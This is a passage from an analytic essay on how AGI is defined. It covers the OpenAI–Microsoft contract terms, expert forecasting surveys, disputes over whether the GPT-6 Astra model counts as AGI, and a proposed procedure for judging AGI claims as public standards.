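- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, as would the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer OpenAI's models to other software developers.
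- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put the share at roughly 20 per cent.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI therefore still gained from a definition of AGI that was easier to meet, and Microsoft from one that was harder to meet, but the definition mattered less than before. Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if they were declared AGI.

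With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone, but OpenAI and Microsoft had not published a definition or criteria for the panel to apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for this and for not naming the panel's members. It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". An independent panel can judge whether a system meets a standard, but without one, its members would have had to choose a definition themselves, and the result could have depended on who was appointed.

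The same agreement used a threshold based on computing power for Microsoft's own work. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Engineers can measure computing power, so it is easier to write into a contract than intelligence. But it is a crude substitute, because two systems trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability.

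On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, and this version appears to be still in force in December 2026.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud services that can offer OpenAI's products | Only Azure for some products until AGI | Any |

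OpenAI's (2026) announcement doesn't mention AGI, but it describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported its removal. The licence and the payments now end on fixed dates, so for these terms the companies don't need to agree on what AGI is, and neither gains from a high or a low bar.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

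Forecasters can't solve the problem this way, since they are trying to predict the date. A 2023 survey shows how much their answers can depend on how the event is described. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others predicted when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

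*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares the results with those of a similar survey from 2022. Each date is the one by which the median forecast gave a 50 per cent chance.

| Event | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
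| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the two answers is still instructive, even though the models that respondents knew in 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. The predicted date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the one for tasks.

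Businesses often take a long time to use what engineers have invented, but this delay doesn't explain the survey's gap well, because both questions told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. The RAND review gives the delay as one explanation, on the grounds that full automation requires businesses to deploy the technology, whereas high-level machine intelligence requires only that it exist.

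The review also lists the gap as a framing effect, which seems closer to the truth. "Every task" is abstract, and a researcher may picture tasks like the ones on which AI is already improving. People who answered the question about full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as a surgeon's, and had tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job they could imagine probably made a distant date seem more plausible. If so, a typical researcher had no settled date in mind for either event, and the difference between the two medians doesn't mean that researchers expected 69 years to pass between them.

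More recent surveys have asked about more specific events. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of experts it plans to survey repeatedly. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less.

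The experts disagreed widely on the mathematics question, even though they didn't need to define intelligence to answer it. Such a forecast is still easy to check, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a solution. Forecasters would have to agree on a threshold for AGI before any single event could settle a forecast about it as clearly.

### How much of the disagreement about dates comes from definitions?

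Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. They separate three events that people tend to run together. First, a system with the relevant abilities exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people start using it widely. Later, it begins to change productivity, employment or national security on a large scale.

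Computer scientists usually forecast the first event and economists the third. A computer scientist could predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across manufacturing took two to four decades to rise. The delay could be much shorter for AI because companies can distribute software almost instantly. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months.

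On Metaculus, a website that combines many users' forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus needs conditions that someone can verify, so it uses a narrower target than many researchers have in mind. Narrower targets are easier to reach, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes forecasts on prediction platforms earlier than those from surveys. Someone who compares 2033 with the 2023 survey's 2047 is therefore comparing forecasts of different events, made by different people in different years.

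Even careful writers can mix up these targets. The RAND review's summary describes high-level machine intelligence as outperforming humans at every task, but a later chapter describes it as doing the work of most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard. Language models wrote most of the review's text. The review lists "conflated distinct concepts" among the errors its human authors had to correct, but they seem to have missed this instance.

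Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement between forecasts, though. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. In one forecasting tournament, skilled generalist forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Agreeing on a threshold would make such disagreements easier to see but wouldn't end them.

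Some conclusions also hold whichever definition one uses. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation. A government checking only whether experts expect rapid progress sooner than they used to can use either question, but to decide when to retrain workers, it needs to know which event the forecasters meant.

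### Are company definitions political instruments?

Fletcher and Khan call the AI companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments". They argue that the definitions direct attention to certain abilities, make existing business models seem legitimate and affect when investors or regulators might demand proof. OpenAI's definition emphasises economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind's refers to "most cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical ones. Fletcher and Khan also think a threshold in a contract can reward companies for postponing a declaration of AGI or staying vague about what their systems can do, even when the technology hasn't changed.

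This criticism fits the contract better than the charter. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition in 2018, and a year later it was still saying that building a product would mean changing its focus. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so OpenAI can't have chosen the words to make it look good. The wording may have suited the company later, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI chose it for that reason.

The contract is different because money did depend on the threshold. In 2024, OpenAI described its progress on a scale of five levels, the highest being AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2024) noted that none of the levels was labelled AGI. OpenAI could therefore report progress without saying how close it was to the point at which Microsoft would lose its rights. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether that was why it left out the label.

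One reply to Fletcher and Khan is that a contract that refers to AGI has to set a threshold somewhere, and any threshold will favour one side. Ordinary contracts have the same problem. An insurer wants a narrow definition of "flood" and a homeowner wants a broad one, but the policy can still be fair if it states how high the water must be and an independent surveyor can measure it. A company's interest in a definition is therefore a reason to examine the definition, but not to reject it.

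But the need for a threshold doesn't justify leaving it vague, keeping it secret or letting one party judge whether a system has reached it. The Microsoft agreement had all of these faults at one time or another. The board's sole authority was probably the worst, because even a precise definition offers little protection if a company judges its own system and benefits from declaring it AGI.

A forecaster usually has less at stake, though Sarma and colleagues warn that people who invest in AI might try to move prediction markets to influence what others believe. Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting something more specific than AGI. The RAND review suggests that governments revise their plans if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. "Substantially" would also need a definition,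 and companies would have an interest in what it was, but researchers could test a system on a software project without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

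## How do unstated purposes create needless disagreement?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in the headline of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, which had tested the model, said it was making no such claim. Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. A reporter asked Brockman whether his statement was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft contract and was now more of a concept for the company's mission and spirit.

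Someone who hears that AGI has arrived may want to know whether to retrain their staff, or whether a research programme has succeeded. A definition that suits one of these purposes can be useless for the other. Two people who don't say which purpose they have in mind can agree about everything a machine does and still argue about whether it is AGI.

Huxiu lists four incompatible definitions of AGI, based on economic value (OpenAI), efficient learning (Chollet), a broad profile of mental faculties (Google DeepMind) and faster scientific research (Anthropic). A machine could meet two of these, and people could still argue for years about whether it was AGI. Huxiu nevertheless argues that the experts' disagreement shows that AGI hasn't arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument. That would follow only if everyone used the same definition.

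### Faulting a definition for a job it never had

Critics often fault a definition for not doing something it wasn't meant to do. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) object that performance-based definitions of AGI, including those in OpenAI's charter and *Levels of AGI*, don't tell researchers what to build. But the charter explains a company's mission, and Morris and colleagues wrote *Levels of AGI* to help compare models, assess risks and measure progress. An engineer who needs a blueprint has good reason to look elsewhere, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu offer one based on the organisation of the human mind. That need doesn't show that the other definitions serve their own purposes badly.

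They also object, more convincingly, that a test score mixes up ability and exposure. A model may fail a question about maritime law because it reasons badly or because its training data contained nothing on the subject, and the score doesn't show which. This counts against using performance-based definitions as measures, and Morris and colleagues did intend theirs as a measure. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also recognise the more general problem, writing that rival definitions may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word".

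### Reading a scale as a threshold

Astra's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was 99.9 per cent, and 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, warns against reading this as "99.9 per cent AGI". A percentage of AGI makes sense only if people have agreed what 100 per cent would be. Huxiu reports that one OpenAI executive put the company's progress at 80 per cent, while another expected AGI by the end of the year.

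The consultancy Forrester provides a clearer case in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It had predicted that AGI would come in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. A system at the competent stage works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", and Forrester thinks this stage has begun. The headline is true if the lowest stage counts as AGI. But most people would call a system that works in one domain narrow AI. A manager who read only the headline might expect a system that could take over any job.

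*Levels of AGI* invites a similar misreading because its lowest general level is called "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a higher level, "Competent AGI", matches what most people had previously meant by AGI. In 2023, one person could therefore have cited the chart to show that ChatGPT was AGI, and another to show that it wasn't.

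### Taking a test for a definition

Turing offered his imitation game as a sufficient condition for thinking, but people who take it for a definition tend to treat every flaw in the game as a finding about intelligence. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, says the judges took the actual humans for human much less often. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that programs can pass by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges, as a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly did. This is a good reason to distrust the game as evidence, but it doesn't tell us what intelligence is.

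The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous post about AGI, denies that passing Turing's imitation game is even sufficient for intelligence. He imagines a look-up table that lists a good reply for every possible conversation. The table would pass, but nobody would think it intelligent. It would have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks its size is irrelevant.

He is right that passing can't be what intelligence *is*. The table is less relevant to real machines, because no computer could store it, so a program that passes must be doing something else. Maudlin adds that language models show how small an unintelligent system can be and still give good answers, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question.

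The ARC tests cause similar confusion because they have "AGI" in their name. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, made this point about Astra's scores in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called success on the test impressive but denied that it proved AGI.

### Changing the definition between claim and reply

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AGI is already here. They started from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

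One objection is that language models have no bodies. Eddy Chen and colleagues replied that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, so the objection shows a bias towards human beings. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found this reply puzzling because Chen and colleagues' own definition refers to human beings. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that people do, the alien could be intelligent and still not meet the definition. Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, complained that the alien example concerns intelligence, while Chen and colleagues needed to show something about *general* intelligence.

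Eddy Chen and colleagues partly answer this. "Almost all" allows exceptions, and they think that motor skills are separable from general intelligence. This may be right, but we would still have to decide which human tasks count, and the alien example doesn't help with that. A reader might accept one definition when judging the claim and a looser one when judging the reply, without noticing the change.

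### Does "superintelligence" make sense?

Wang points out that whether machines can be more intelligent than people depends on what intelligence is. If it is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can have more of it than people, and probably will, because the set for machines keeps growing while the set for people stays roughly the same.

But if intelligence means following certain principles, as Wang believes, nothing would count as superintelligence. To build an intelligent machine, researchers would have to understand the principles well enough to program them. The machine might be much better than people at some problems, but it would still follow principles that its makers understood. Wang says that beings with completely different principles, beyond our comprehension, would be better described as "artificial gods".

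Suppose a safety researcher warns about superintelligence and Wang replies that there can be no such thing. They might still agree that machines will one day solve a huge number of problems that people can't. They would actually disagree about whether people who understand a machine's principles can also understand and control what it does, and no definition of intelligence can settle that. Chess gives some reason to doubt that they can, since a programmer can know exactly how an engine searches and have no idea why its next move is good.

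### One model under eight definitions

People who accept the same results for GPT-6 Astra have reached very different verdicts about it. The argument started with the September model, though OpenAI had a newer version by December.

- It scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize.
- OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics. It reported 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which uses complex professional tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work.
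- Huxiu reports that it can work alone for 12 hours if a 50 per cent success rate is good enough, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80 per cent.
- It invents its own notation while working on an unfamiliar problem, but Huxiu says it throws this away afterwards and can't build on it in later tasks.
- OpenAI published no score for it on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes.

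AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. In September, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Wang: adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources | No for the model alone, unclear if it keeps notes | Application of his conditions |
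| Legg and Hutter: expected reward across all computable environments | No verdict, because the scale has no threshold | Application of their formula |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | "Not claiming that it is AGI" | Published by ARC Prize |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Open | Published by EconoTimes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches an educated adult on ten abilities | Open without scores for all ten | Application of their test |
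| *Levels of AGI*: performance and breadth | At least "Emerging AGI" | Application of the levels |
| *Nature* commentary: broad and deep competence | Yes | Application of its standard |
| Forrester: four stages | Yes, at the lowest stage | Published by Forrester |

Testing Astra on a large sample of paid work and on all ten abilities could settle the two open verdicts. But no test could decide between Wang and the *Nature* commentary, because Wang wants to know whether a system keeps changing with experience, while the commentary is about what a system can do now.

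Like disagreement, agreement can be superficial. Forrester and the *Nature* commentary both lead to a "yes", but Forrester's "yes" requires only supervised work in one domain. ARC Prize declines to claim that Astra is AGI, which is weaker than claiming that it isn't.

### Banning the word

A simple way to find out how much of a dispute is about words is to restate it without the disputed word. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book, takes this method from the party game Taboo, in which players describe something without using the obvious words. Its example is the old puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. Albert says yes because he means vibrations in the air, and Barry says no because he means an experience in someone's mind. When they can't use the word "sound", they find that they agree about both the vibrations and the experience.

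The philosopher David Chalmers described a more careful version in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides try to state their disagreement without using the disputed word. If they can find a sentence they still disagree about, and that disagreement was part of the original dispute, the dispute was about more than the word. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* contains an example of such a disagreement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says "We got AGI when we started to have language." He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the language models of the time were general in the way that the 1945 computer ENIAC was. ENIAC was slow and had little memory, but people could program it for many purposes. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, doubts that today's models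 qualify, because he thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the entire internet.

Restated without the words "AGI", "general" and "intelligent", the claims of Agüera y Arcas and Bach could easily both be right. Agüera y Arcas is saying that people can ask language models to do an open-ended range of things, including some that nobody trained them to do. Bach is saying that the models need far more data and computing power than they should.

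The method has limits, because people tend to replace a banned word with another that raises the same dispute. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does what he could do himself, but faster. To find out whether anyone disagrees, he would have to give up the word "creative" too, perhaps by describing a kind of idea that he expects Astra never to produce. The meaning of a word can also have practical consequences. While money depended on the AGI clause, OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't treat its meaning as merely verbal. They effectively banned the word when they replaced the clause with fixed dates.

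### Two arguments from 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of how an early version of GPT-4 performed on problems from fields such as mathematics, programming and law. The paper suggested that one could reasonably see the model as an early, incomplete version of AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model had done and argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. The word "incomplete" probably added to the disagreement, because an incomplete version of something may or may not count as that thing.

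Part of the dispute was also about facts. People can agree about a model's answers and disagree about how it got them. Later that year Marcus argued that nobody can tell how general a model's abilities are without knowing its training data, because the answers may have been in that data. Outsiders couldn't check whether GPT-4 had been trained on a particular problem, because its training data was secret.

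Marcus was replying to Shane Legg, who had written on Twitter that AGI was probably not far off. Legg used AGI to mean "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus accused him of quietly moving the goalposts. When they discussed the term publicly in 2022, Marcus's definition had required flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Legg thought other people had moved the goalposts by setting a standard that most humans wouldn't meet.

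Marcus also quoted Legg's 2022 statement and recalled no controversy at the time. But people often ignore a difference in wording until something depends on it. To explain how the standard had fallen, Marcus compared Legg's new definition with his own earlier one. That comparison doesn't show that Legg had changed his mind. Marcus also shortened Legg's definition to beating most untrained people "most of the time", although Legg had written "virtually all" tasks.

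Marcus and Legg seem to have wanted the definition for different purposes. Marcus wanted AGI to mean a machine that people could rely on, and he pointed out that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic. Legg's wording compares machines with people, so a machine that made slightly fewer mistakes than a typical adult would meet his standard, but Marcus might not consider it reliable enough.

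People who stop using the word "AGI" still have a lot to disagree about. Marcus doubted that machines were close to typical people at driving in unusual conditions, answering questions about a film, or following the rules of a game that someone had just explained. Evidence can settle these points, and some is now available. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Marcus found this impressive, but said the key question was how robust the ability was. Huxiu's figures of 12 hours and 70 minutes suggest that he was right to ask about robustness, but they don't settle whether reliability belongs in the definition.

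### The *Nature* commentary and its critics

Eddy Chen and colleagues wanted to judge machines by the standards people apply to one another. They define breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance within each. As Johnson explains, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They thought leading models had already reached the first two tiers, and that few people ever reach the third.

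Some of the objections disappear when people stop using the term "general intelligence." Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals and pursue them. Eddy Chen and colleagues accepted that the language models of the time didn't form independent goals, but compared them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. The two sides agree about what the models do, so their dispute is over whether to call them generally intelligent. Autonomy still matters a great deal to anyone asking whether a machine is safe, and Chen and colleagues agree that it makes responsible design urgent.

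The dispute about learning is similar. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. The commentary accepts that the models need more data but replies that a chess master who took ten years to learn is just as good as one who took a year. This is true of their skill at chess, though on Chollet's definition the faster learner may well be more intelligent.

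Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse the commentary of redefining AGI. Citing Legg and Hutter, they say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence, especially in unfamiliar situations. But the term has no single original meaning, since Gubrud had used it in 1997 for machines that could replace human brains in industry and war. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to judging intelligence by behaviour without looking at the mechanism behind it. Yet Legg and Hutter's formula also ignores mechanism, because it counts only the rewards that an agent's actions earn. A narrower claim, that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, would be easier to defend.

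These disagreements do raise questions of fact. In one experiment, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final classifications often matched, but people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement when evidence was thin. The models usually gave confident answers, even when the researchers told them the evidence was uncertain. A newsroom would want to know about this difference, whatever it called the models. Researchers can also repeat the experiment with newer models.

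Their economic evidence is less relevant. They cite an estimate that AI will raise overall productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years, and find such figures hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But the commentary makes no claim about productivity, and a technology can take decades to raise it, as electricity did in American factories. Some of their factual claims also quickly became outdated. They described the models' mathematical successes as mainly rapid search and recombination of known techniques, and cited a few problems posed by Paul Erdős. Within months, OpenAI put forward an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

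In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) disagrees with the commentary about what counts as evidence. Engineers know that language models work by predicting text, so Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without adding intelligence. To establish AGI, someone would have to find behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

This standard seems too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour entirely by the firing of nerve cells, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. "It predicts text" is also a very incomplete explanation, because it leaves out what a model computes to predict well. Bergen, one of the commentary's four authors, says that engineers built these systems without understanding why they succeeded.

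Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's claim to functionalism, a theory that defines mental states by what they do. Banning the word "intelligence" wouldn't end this part of the argument, because people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about whether functionalism is true.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, rejects the commentary's question. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This view fits the disputes over goals and learning speed, but it fits the news experiment less well, because whether a model can tell when it lacks evidence has a definite answer.

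### Is intelligence an essentially contested concept?

People may not be able to end most of these arguments just by saying what they want a definition for. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as democracy and art, are "essentially contested". Competent speakers will go on disagreeing about how to apply them, however much evidence they have, because the words both describe something and praise it. If two people call different systems of government "democratic", neither will be satisfied with "democratic in your sense", because each thinks their own system deserves the name.

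Aguilera Briones thinks intelligence has several of the features Gallie described. It is a term of praise, it has many parts, people revise it as new cases appear, and rival groups know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the rivals to recognise a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Humans are the obvious candidate for that example. The *Nature* commentary treats them as the paradigm of general intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general.

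Subasioglu and Subasioglu unintentionally provide good evidence for Gallie's view, because they stated their purpose and still wanted the prestigious word "intelligence". They say that their definition is a stipulation and doesn't describe what the word has always meant. They considered neutral names but chose "True Intelligence". They admit that this name implies other systems aren't truly intelligent, and they compare it to a flag planted in contested territory.

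Gallie's view therefore gives good reason to expect the argument over the word to continue, but people can often act without settling it. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about how historians will see the period, not as the result of a measurement, and doubts that Astra is AGI. He adds that whether it is AGI may matter less for education than people think, because a system can make schools' assumptions obsolete without satisfying every philosopher's definition. For example, a head teacher can find out whether Astra can write the homework without deciding whether it is AGI.

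### A proposal for judging AGI claims

Some decisions do need a public yes or no. In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for these cases, called DAF-AGI. It doesn't define AGI. It examines how well a proposed definition would work as a public standard, giving it a mark of low, partial or high on each of five criteria:

- whether it leads to a test with a result that others could reproduce
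- whether it requires breadth, so that nobody can pass by choosing convenient tasks
- whether it says if a system must set its own goals
- whether it names an exact standard of comparison, such as the median adult
- whether results from different years remain comparable

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the marks, because a total would hide the differences between definitions. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the rules.

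| Definition | Test | Breadth | Goals | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet and the ARC tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

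Aguilera Briones illustrates the procedure with the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, this claim could hold only under the loose definition in the top row. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare systems with a well-educated adult, but they require a match on all ten abilities, and the models they tested did not meet that standard. The claim sounds strong because it uses the same demanding comparison without that requirement.

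The proposal avoids one of the most common mistakes in this debate by stating its purpose. Aguilera Briones says that a low mark means a definition is bad at settling public claims, not that it is wrong about intelligence, and that anyone who wants to forecast AGI or warn early of danger should weigh the criteria differently. The audit is also useful because it would have drawn attention to the years when OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, however good the definition was.

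The marks are less convincing. Aguilera Briones gives Chollet's definition top marks for settling claims because it comes with a test. But nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, so the mark applies to the ARC puzzles instead, and ARC Prize says that a perfect score on them wouldn't establish AGI. Low contest scores in 2025 seemed to be a clear reason to deny that AGI had arrived, but the high scores in 2026 are not an equally clear reason to say that it has.

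The definition in the top row is also a composite that Aguilera Briones wrote from several common formulations, and its low marks partly reflect its vague wording. Legg's 2023 definition specifies typical human performance, and the *Nature* commentary requires breadth, so either might have scored higher.

Aguilera Briones also has a political aim, which is to help countries that have to regulate AI using definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in one Latin American index produce about 6.6 per cent of global output but receive only 1.12 per cent of global AI investment. Aguilera Briones argues that such countries needn't write their own definitions but should be able to question imported ones and refuse later changes. This proposal is sensible and doesn't depend on the marks. Aguilera Briones discloses a professional interest in the idea, which is part of a wider research programme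 on "algorithmic sovereignty".

The procedure can't determine which definition a government should adopt, and Aguilera Briones doesn't claim it can. A minister might reasonably prefer the charter's definition despite its middling marks, because the ministry has to deal with unemployment. No one yet knows whether the marks are reliable enough to help with that choice, since Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring. Several teams could find out by scoring the same definitions independently and comparing their results.
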